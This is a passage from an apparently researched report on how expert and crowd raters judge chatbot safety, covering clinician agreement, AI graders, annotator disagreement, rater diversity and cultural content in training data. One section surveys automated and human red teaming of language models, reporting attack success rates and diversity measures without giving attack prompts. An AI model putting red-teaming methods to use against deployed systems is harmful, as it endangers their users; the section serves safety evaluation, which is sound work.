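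The clinicians agree much less about which replies to reject than the 74% figure suggests. Of the 20 replies that the first clinician rejects, the second rejects only 7. If each clinician had accepted half the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% would have given a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as fair but does not give the share of replies they rejected, so nobody outside the company can convert the agreement rate to kappa.

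### HealthBench and its automated graders

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, a grader decides whether a reply meets one written criterion at a time. The project involved 262 physicians, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which reanalysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgments.

Even with such narrow questions, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which gives a kappa of slightly under 0.4. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Physicians usually agreed about clearly good or bad replies and split over borderline ones. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

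Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore make labels more consistent by giving physicians more information, but the improvement would probably be small because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. Simple features such as length predicted this only slightly better than chance, and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. This casts some doubt on methods that send only the hard cases to people, although those methods generally use other signals, which the reanalysis did not test.

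When grading HealthBench replies, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro-F1 score was 0.709. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, which matters when most criteria are met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but score only about 0.44.

Results with other graders have been more mixed. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five AI graders on 6,853 of the HealthBench judgments. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than physicians did, while the largest open models did so more often. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a set of English cases, compared with 0.728 for physicians' agreement with one another.

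A larger grader isn't necessarily better. On 82,500 judgments in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, a strict GPT-5.1 grader averaged 0.759 when compared with two groups of physicians, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 0.777. The difficult judgments were often about plausible replies that implied something important without stating it, such as a limit on medication or when to seek emergency care.

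AI graders can also agree with physicians on most criteria but give different overall scores. In *MedRealMM* (2026), AI graders agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with one another, but the physicians' scores averaged about 7 points higher. GPT-5 agreed with the panel more often on what a reply should avoid than on what it should include.

No single general-purpose model matched physicians' agreement on all five tasks in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026). On one task, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini did so 68%. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking an AI grader against physicians separately for each criterion. This is sensible and takes far less physician time than grading every reply, but it requires keeping a set of physicians' judgments for comparison.

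### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating expert labels as a gold standard. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imagined users with mental health problems, varying symptom severity and how openly the user described the symptoms. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to all 90. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples, then scored the 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written each reply.

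The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or other error. Researchers conventionally call values below 0.40 poor.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
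| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Across all eight qualities the figure was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected the replies themselves.

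The three psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings of replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues describe disagreement as highest for suicide and self-harm, though in their figures it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

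In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with different but fairly coherent views of good care. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was usually satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not seek help. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know, and wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including almost all of those that Expert A gave a 4.

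The study probably makes expert feedback look somewhat less useful for training than it is. Most replies scored well, and when replies differ little in quality, even modest disagreement produces a low intraclass correlation. The measure also counts a consistent difference in strictness between psychiatrists as disagreement. Such a difference would matter less for preference labels, because a rater who takes a point off both replies still prefers the same one. The psychiatrists did not compare replies in pairs, so the study can't show how often they would have preferred different replies.

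The paper's account of Expert C's views is also inconsistent with its published scale for severity of harm, on which 5 means no foreseeable harm. An average of 4.73 would make Expert C the rater least worried about danger, but the paper treats high scores as signs of greater harm and concludes that Expert C saw the replies as both more dangerous and less helpful. If the psychiatrists used the published scale, that conclusion is wrong, although Expert C still applied a strict standard on boundaries.

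### Averaging incompatible views

When three experts give one reply different scores, a developer will usually average them. Averaging reduces random errors, but it works badly when the experts want different things from a reply.

Suppose two experts score three possible chatbot replies to a user who hints at suicidal thoughts. The first cares most about keeping the user talking, and the second about making the chatbot's limits clear.

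| Reply | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and specific, but never mentions being an AI | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| States that it is an AI and gives a crisis line, but says little else | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Vaguely sympathetic, with a passing mention of professional help | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A reward model trained on the averages would score all three replies equally, so it would not steer the chatbot away from the vague one, which neither expert would choose. If the panel instead had two experts of the first kind and one of the second, the warm reply would average 3.7 and the one with the crisis line 2.3. The chatbot's approach to suicidal users would depend on whom the company happened to recruit, and hiring more experts in the same proportions would not change that.

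Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping their ratings separate. A crisis service could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its users. This is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user could be idly curious or in immediate danger. They also suggest that strong disagreement between experts should trigger more cautious behaviour or human review, which seems more useful than averaging the ratings.

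### Clinicians who did agree

Clinicians can agree with each other much more when the questions they answer are more concrete. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated safety test for conversations with users at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and imaginary users. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation, using a form with items such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts.

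The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Four AI judges using the same form scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' consensus, and each gave nearly the same ratings when it repeated the task.

Several things besides the form may have helped the clinicians agree. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations. Spring Health employees also wrote the study. Agreement was still far from complete. When two clinicians disagreed, most commonly one considered the chatbot's behaviour best practice and the other considered it potentially very harmful.

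The AI judges identified 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. Missing 15% to 23% is too many for the final check on a reply to a suicidal user, but may be acceptable for comparing two versions of a chatbot.

*VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the test, attributes AI judges' agreement with clinicians partly to narrower questions asked in a fixed order. Writing good questions therefore seems to be an important part of what clinicians contribute, and it reduces the need for them afterwards. But agreement doesn't prove that the form is right, because clinicians and AI judges can agree perfectly while missing a kind of harm that the form leaves out.

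### Error, unclear instructions and different values

Developers need to know why raters disagree before they can decide what to do about it. Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people can't always explain their decisions accurately. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead infers each rater's implicit rules from the labels alone.

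Their method starts with a list of things that can happen in a conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a model changing the subject. An AI model marks which ones occur in each conversation. The researchers then look for simple combinations that predict when a particular rater will call a reply unsafe. One rater's rule might be that a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject. The researchers compare these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels to see where the rater differs from the experts.

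To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as harmless in one set of labels and drugs as harmless in another, and the method recovered the difference. With five AI raters on two safety datasets, the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly. They then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. The users in these conversations were often provocative, but the raters' task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.

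| Source of disagreement | Example from DICES | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Some raters marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful | Train raters better and check their work |
| Unclear instructions | The instructions did not settle whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a harmful remark | Rewrite the instructions |
| Different values | Some groups of raters accepted a gentle change of subject after a false claim, while others considered it unsafe | Decide whose view to follow, or how to combine them |

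Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it doesn't help with unclear instructions or a misreading that many raters share. When raters disagree because their values differ, more labels can show how many people hold each view, but a developer still has to choose between the views.

It is often hard to tell whether experts disagree because their instructions are unclear or because their values differ, as the psychiatrists' scores show. On their scale for boundaries, a 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fits neither description, so Expert A could reasonably give it a 4 and Expert C a 2. Jafari and colleagues attribute the gap to values, and the interviews support them.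 A better scale would probably have removed some of the gap, but someone would still have had to decide whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI.

An inferred rule may predict a rater's labels without being the rule the rater uses. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why people differ, and they haven't yet tested whether acting on its findings makes raters agree more or chatbots behave better.

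### Human and automated red teaming

Experts can also find harms by red teaming, but software can now generate far more tests than people can. Comparing the two fairly requires more than counting successful tests, since a thousand versions of the same test reveal only one fault. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many kinds of threat the tests cover, how far each test differs from known ones, and how many distinct, confirmed faults the system finds in a given time. Experts check a sample of the results for false alarms.

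*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports that its automated system covered a wider range of tests without people having to select them. The system succeeded in 75% of attempts when it used only methods devised by people, and in 78% when it used only methods it had devised itself. It succeeded more often when it used both, though the paper gives two different figures for that success rate, 82% and 86%.

Variety has been harder to automate. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) observed that earlier automated methods usually produced tests that were either varied or successful, but not both. They improved variety by rewarding the system for tests unlike its previous ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking variety alongside the success rate,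 since reinforcement learning and repeated training on narrow output can both reduce it. A system could achieve a high success rate by finding the same weakness repeatedly, and the developer would learn very little from the tests.

Cost per attempt is a poor basis for comparing automated and human testing, even though each automated attempt is much cheaper. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that automated systems may make orders of magnitude more attempts than people and still be more efficient in time or faults found. Human testers also range from beginners to experts, so their average success rate can understate how well the best of them perform.

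Checking results can cost more than producing them. Suppose software reports 1,000 apparent faults at 10 cents each, or $100 in total. If a specialist paid $100 an hour spends three minutes checking each one, the checking costs $5,000. Checking only a sample would cost much less but would leave some false alarms in place.

Developers can't easily remove specialists from safety testing in specialised fields. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated judges to decide which tests had succeeded, but acknowledges that human evaluation would have been preferable. For some of its tests, only someone with specialist knowledge could tell whether the output was harmful. It also did not specifically train or test the system in languages other than English. Automation may therefore move specialists from inventing tests to judging the results, while speakers of other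 languages, such as Swahili, may still have to do both.

### How much expert work developers need

Clinicians rated 1,800 replies for OpenAI, far fewer than the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The clinicians also wrote example replies, so their total contribution was larger, but OpenAI doesn't say how many they wrote. Still, a few hundred experts who define harms, write criteria and check AI graders would be a very different workforce from tens of thousands of people labelling replies.

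This expert work probably has to continue as models change. One of the AI judges tested by Bentley and colleagues had a reliability of 0.92 against clinicians on conversations with GPT-4o, but only 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a judge approved for one chatbot needs checking again for the next. New kinds of harm also have to be defined. In 2025, for example, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

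OpenAI said in a later update that it had worked with mental health and safety experts for more than two years, and described teaching ChatGPT to notice risk that emerges gradually over a conversation. In another update, it described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. This is evidence that a leading developer finds continuing expert advice useful, though OpenAI also faces lawsuits over such conversations, which give it a legal reason to consult clinicians.

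These studies do not show that safety requires continuous, large-scale labelling. The clinicians' ratings compare finished models and the agreement studies compare raters, so neither shows what happens when a developer trains a model on less feedback.

A small panel also gives each member's views a lot of influence. All three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues trained in the United States, so even their wide disagreement may understate how much clinicians differ around the world.

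## Surveys of how different groups judge the same answers

Researchers have asked large and varied groups to rate the same chatbot answers to find out whether people from different backgrounds judge them differently. Developers can hire whichever raters are available only if the groups agree, because otherwise the choice of raters affects how the model behaves.

### A hundred opinions of one conversation

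Most labelling projects have three to five people judge each item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each judge the 350 provocative conversations that Oesterling and colleagues later reanalysed. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. The researchers recruited people of different races and ages in roughly balanced numbers, then excluded 19 raters for careless work. The remaining raters gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

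A pool this large can measure a split in opinion that a small pool would miss or exaggerate. Suppose 30% of people would find a reply harmful. If a developer picks five raters at random, there is about a 16% chance that most of them will call the reply harmful and about a 17% chance that none of them will.

Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics influenced safety judgments more than others. Among racial groups, Latino raters agreed with one another most when measured by inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

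The crowd's majority also disagreed with trust and safety experts in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe, and in only 4% it was the other way round. Replacing the experts with a majority vote of this varied crowd would therefore have made the labels much more permissive. The experts write the rules that raters follow, so they may have noticed violations that an ordinary user wouldn't know about or mind. But a majority vote also hides every case in which 30% or 40% of the crowd shared the expert's concern.

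### What a majority label leaves out

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with a herbal remedy, and the chatbot dismisses the remedy as superstition. Of 100 raters, 70 find the reply acceptable and 30 find it harmful. All 30 come from the one community that uses the remedy, and they expect an insulted user to stop asking questions and take the two together. A developer who keeps only the majority label records the reply as acceptable, with no trace of the 30 objections in the dataset.

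Keeping the percentages is better, but it doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the 30 objectors are spread evenly across all communities.

| What the developer keeps | Objectors all from one community | Objectors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Share of all votes | 30% harmful | 30% harmful |
| Share of votes by community | 100% harmful in one, 0% elsewhere | 30% harmful in each |

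Only the last row would prompt the developer to ask that community what is wrong with the reply. The developer can't fill in that row without knowing who the raters are, and most preference datasets contain little information about their raters.

Keeping every vote isn't enough to protect the minority either. A reward model trained on all 100 votes still scores the majority's preferred reply higher, and training then moves the chatbot towards that reply.

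For smaller communities, the more common problem is that none of their members judges the reply. If a community makes up 3% of the workforce and five random workers judge each reply, about 86% of replies will reach nobody from that community.

### Ratings from people born in 75 countries

The DICES raters judged conversations that other people had written, whereas Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let people talk to chatbots about subjects they chose themselves. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations each: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people in their community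 or country. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

People's backgrounds somewhat influenced what they discussed. The researchers found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region did.

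Preferences between models also varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, LLaMA-7b seven places lower among Asian participants, and PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans. Some of this variation may be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about the order of the top ten models. Rankings depended on the subject of the conversation too. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but poorly when people could discuss anything.

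Kirk and colleagues then simulated one group choosing a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew small groups from the participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. Models picked by groups of 100 American men suited the American sample as a whole less well than models picked by representative groups of 100.

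Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to make slightly better choices for the sample as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model was chosen by Americans at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others. Random picking would give 25%. The models date from 2023, so the rankings are no longer useful, but newer models would probably divide people too.

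### Training models on one group's ratings

Differences between raters matter for safety only if they change the model, which Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (November 2025). They had a model without safety training answer questions about gender, many of which were hostile. They sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy, which produced a wide range of answers. Then 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

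According to the paper, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages compare odds (the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't), so the differences in agreement are smaller than they sound.

| Group compared with | Quality | Difference in odds | If half of the comparison group agreed, agreement in the other group |
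|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxic | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotionally aware | 27% higher | 56% |
| Black with white participants | Emotionally aware | 44% higher | 59% |
| Black with white participants | Sensitive | 58% higher | 61% |

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.33 and 0.44 for each of the six groups used in the training experiment, far below the 0.77 that clinicians reached on the suicide-risk form. A developer therefore can't treat the judgments of one Black rater or one conservative rater as those of the whole group.

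Whether raters were German or American made no significant difference to their ratings of toxicity, sensitivity, stereotyping or helpfulness. This is some evidence that raters from different countries don't necessarily judge differently, but both countries are rich and Western. The answers also came from one English-language source and were machine-translated for the German raters.

Ali and colleagues next trained separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated.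 For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not change emotional awareness.

This shows that the choice of raters changes how a model behaves, but not that feedback from white or liberal raters trains models better. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for emotional awareness, and its scores may be closer to the judgments of white liberals. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers, with 85% agreement, but that doesn't show whether Black users would have given the same scores, so a model that suited them better could have scored worse.

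### Combining ratings, and what it costs

In the same experiment, the method of combining ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

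Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority rating. They conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information about safety and that including more perspectives improves safety.

The amount of data could explain part of this. Each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all produced about three times as many labels as a majority vote. Raters gave identical scores to only about 15% of answers, which would leave roughly 260 for training on unanimous ones. But averaging, which also produces only one label per answer, worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Averages preserve how strongly people felt, so the benefit may have come from recording degrees of toxicity rather than from including minority opinions. In a separate test, training on a five-point scale reduced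 toxicity 22% more than training on yes-or-no ratings, which supports this reading.

The experiment also found a trade-off between the two qualities. Models trained only to be less toxic improved by 0.243 on toxicity, while models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware improved by 0.159, about a third less. The second group was also not significantly more emotionally aware than the first. The ratings suggest why these aims can conflict, since raters judged about a fifth of the answers they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well. For example, an answer expressing rage at a murderer on a grieving user's behalf may be both.

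More varied raters also can't help much if all the answers they see are alike. The research behind Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset from Meta cited by Ali and colleagues, found that the preferences of 21 leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If both replies to a question reflect the same values, a rater with different values can only choose the less bad one. The same research therefore proposes ways to make models generate more varied answers for people to compare. On this evidence, developers who spend more on recruiting raters from many countries should also show them more varied answers.

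### Three roles for a rater

Before choosing raters, a developer needs to know what their judgments are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles.

A rater's job may be to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, this way, and favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If this is the job, a rater who disagrees with the designers is mistaken, and a varied workforce has no particular value.

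A rater may instead give evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's standards, such as whether a joke is offensive. A pharmacist is a good source on the dose, while the joke calls for a cross-section of the community or someone who knows its views well.

Finally, a rater may have authority, meaning that the developer has reason to follow the rater's judgment, correct or not, because of whom the rater represents. One person hired from a website has no such authority. Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group could have it, as a kind of small legislature, if the developer agrees to respect its decisions.

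| Role | Whom to hire | How to treat disagreement | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error | Is this dose correct? |
| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community | As part of the finding | Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? |
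| Authority | A random, representative sample | As something to settle by a fair procedure | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? |

How much the 30 objections to the herbal remedy reply count depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers can read the reply and overrule all 100 of them. If the question is whether users will hide the remedy and take both medicines, only the 30 have first-hand knowledge, and the 70 votes against them are nearly irrelevant. If the ratings are evidence about standards, the 30 objections show that the reply is offensive in one community and acceptable elsewhere. If the panel holds authority, the 70 might win, although some philosophers doubt that majority rule is fair to a group that always loses.

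Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of both. A company might recruit a representative panel and then dismiss members who disagree with its own staff. Coyne warns that companies can also advertise public input while keeping control, which makes the public appear partly responsible for a harmful answer. He recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities, each with its own kind of rater.

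The roles also involve different amounts of continuing work. New medicines and new slang require new evidence. Exercising authority may take much less labour, because a representative group can choose the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI. That group might need to meet again only to revise the principles.

### Finding people and earning their trust

Recruiting a varied group takes more effort than accepting whoever signs up. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. Outside Britain and the United States, its workers were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 separate national studies and gave each region of the world a similar share of places. The final group still overrepresented white, Western and educated people. All participants spoke English, which excluded people who spoke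 only Swahili, for example.

Paying all 1,500 participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes cost about £15,750 before fees and staff time. A company like Mercor could easily afford that, so participants' pay was not the main obstacle. Reaching people who don't use paid-survey websites would require translators and local organisations, which would probably cost far more per person.

Having many people judge each conversation is more expensive. The median DICES rating took about two minutes, so 123 ratings of one conversation take roughly four hours of paid work. A developer could hardly do this for more than a million comparisons, but it could use a sample to find out which subjects divide people, then assign its more varied raters mainly to those subjects.

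Raters also have to trust researchers with personal information. Researchers can find that one community objects to a reply only if its members disclose their ethnicity, religion or politics, and these details are sometimes recorded alongside a conversation about abortion or war. Aroyo and colleagues let raters decline to answer any question about themselves. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the conversations for identifying details and prohibited users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. People with the most to fear from exposure are probably the least likely to volunteer, yet in some countries they may be best able to recognise a dangerous answer.

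Payment and consent forms give participants little power. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work seldom share in the profits. A community may reasonably ask what it gets for explaining its values to a foreign company.

### Noise and prejudice

Some of the disagreement in these studies was carelessness, and a sceptic could argue that varied raters simply make the labels noisier. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 15% of their raters, and Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited. Both teams looked for people who worked too fast or repeatedly gave the same rating. These checks remove careless raters, but they could also remove someone who sincerely believes that every provocative conversation in the set is unsafe.

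Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error. A simple test would be to show raters some replies twice, since careless raters will contradict themselves more often than raters with unusual but settled views. Huang and colleagues instead weight raters by their agreement with the consensus, which can't distinguish between these two groups.

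The worry about prejudice is harder to answer. If the 30 objectors came from a community that considers any friendly mention of a gay couple harmful, their votes would look the same as those about the remedy. A developer who records where raters come from can learn that a community objects, but not whether the model should change in response.

To do that, the developer needs to know the raters' reasons. The DICES questions help a little, since raters use them to indicate whether they saw danger, bias or something else. A pharmacist can check a rater's claim that users will mix two medicines, but a claim that certain people shouldn't be mentioned isn't about danger. Coyne points out that even a panel with authority need not have unlimited discretion. A developer could therefore let a panel decide the tone of answers about religion without letting it remove a minority from those answers.

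A uniform workforce also has prejudices, and they are harder to detect because nobody in it objects. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, men had 21% lower odds than women of seeing stereotypes in the same answers. An all-male workforce would have labelled stereotypes more consistently, but only because the people most likely to disagree were missing.

### What people want in general and in practice

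Asking people in a survey what they want from AI is cheaper than having them rate conversations, but the two methods can give different results. In the survey stage of PRISM, most people agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, and the average score for that was 54. After real conversations, the reasons they gave for preferring an answer correlated only weakly with their survey ratings. A developer who relied on the survey alone would know what people endorse in principle, but not which answers they would choose in a real conversation.

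Ratings of real answers are also hard to interpret because people respond to presentation as well as content. PRISM participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to those that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. These and other features of style together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Still, when a model gets higher ratings in Africa than in Asia, the ratings alone can't show whether African participants share its values, like its manner or asked it different questions. A highly rated answer also may not be good for the person who receives it.

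These surveys also can't show how often developers need to repeat them. PRISM collected all its ratings between 22 November and 22 December 2023. If a community's judgments change slowly, a survey every few years might be enough to keep a model acceptable to it. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same communities to rate the same answers again, and then test whether models trained on the newer ratings behave differently.

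## Tests of models across languages and cultures

If people from different communities judge the same answers differently, models may behave worse in communities that supply little feedback. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take two painkillers with a glass of tap water. The advice is harmless in Zurich but can make someone ill in a town where people have to boil their water first. A perfect Swahili translation would carry the same risk. Testing the model's grammar or its knowledge of painkillers would not reveal the problem, but a local reader would probably notice it.

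Languages with few raters usually have little pretraining text too, so a gap in test results between languages does not by itself show that the shortage of raters is the cause. Developers can get more text from archives and broadcasters without hiring data workers.

### How much cultural content each stage of training contains

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the data used to train models relates to culture. The researchers, who work at Cohere Labs, part of the AI company Cohere, had one of the company's models tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. The tags recorded whether an item involved cultural knowledge, customs, preferences or stereotypes, or more general references such as food and holidays. Other tags gave the item's subject, its language and the place it was about.

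| Stage of training | Dataset | Items with cultural content | Medical items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 6% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% | 5% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the cultural share of the data from one training stage to the next, but in their own figures the share is larger in the preference data than in the fine-tuning data. The difference is due to mathematics, which makes up 42% of the fine-tuning items and only 4% of the preference items. When mathematics is excluded, the cultural share is between 18% and 19% in both. Mathematics makes up 89% of the items in the reasoning data.

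The drop in cultural content after pretraining is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers tagged whole documents from the pretraining data but only the questions or instructions from the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention something cultural, such as a festival, than a one-line question is. It is fairer to compare the fine-tuning data with real conversations, where they also tagged only what users wrote. About 24% of those items had cultural content, twice the share in the fine-tuning data, so users seem to raise culture more often than this kind of training prepares a model for.

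The share was very different in datasets that many people wrote for the purpose. It was 68% in the Aya Dataset, which a multilingual community wrote, and 50% in PRISM, whose organisers had asked people to discuss their values. Both datasets are tiny compared with CulturaX, which has about 7 billion items.

Adding languages kept increasing the number of places the data covered, but the share of the data about culture soon stopped rising. The language of a text can also be a poor guide to the place it describes. Of the Portuguese items in the pretraining sample that were about culture and named a place, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. Only one of the 50 most common locations in the sample was African, so a model could learn fluent Swahili but little about Tanzanian pharmacies.

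Few of the medical questions in the preference data have any cultural content, which limits what later feedback can do. A Tanzanian rater can correct a model's errors about local medicine only if some of the questions involve local medicine. Hiring more varied raters without changing the questions would leave much of their knowledge unused.

Sahu and colleagues also used their tags to try to improve a small model with 3.35 billion parameters. They first gave it extra fine-tuning on only the cultural items, which raised accuracy on a test of social norms by 0.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy in mathematics by 5 points. They then took the pretrained version, which had not been fine-tuned, and fine-tuned it on all the items, most of them with tags attached. Compared with the same training without tags, this raised accuracy on social norms from 65.4% to 73.4% and on a test of stereotyping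 from 41.3% to 47.3%, but lowered accuracy on everyday local knowledge from 30% to 29%.

The second result is some evidence against the need for more human labour, because a model produced the tags. But tags can only help a model use what is already in the data. Most of the data came from 50,000 English prompts translated into 66 other languages, and translation adds little local knowledge. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of what it learns in pretraining it later forgets.

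### Reward models on cultural questions

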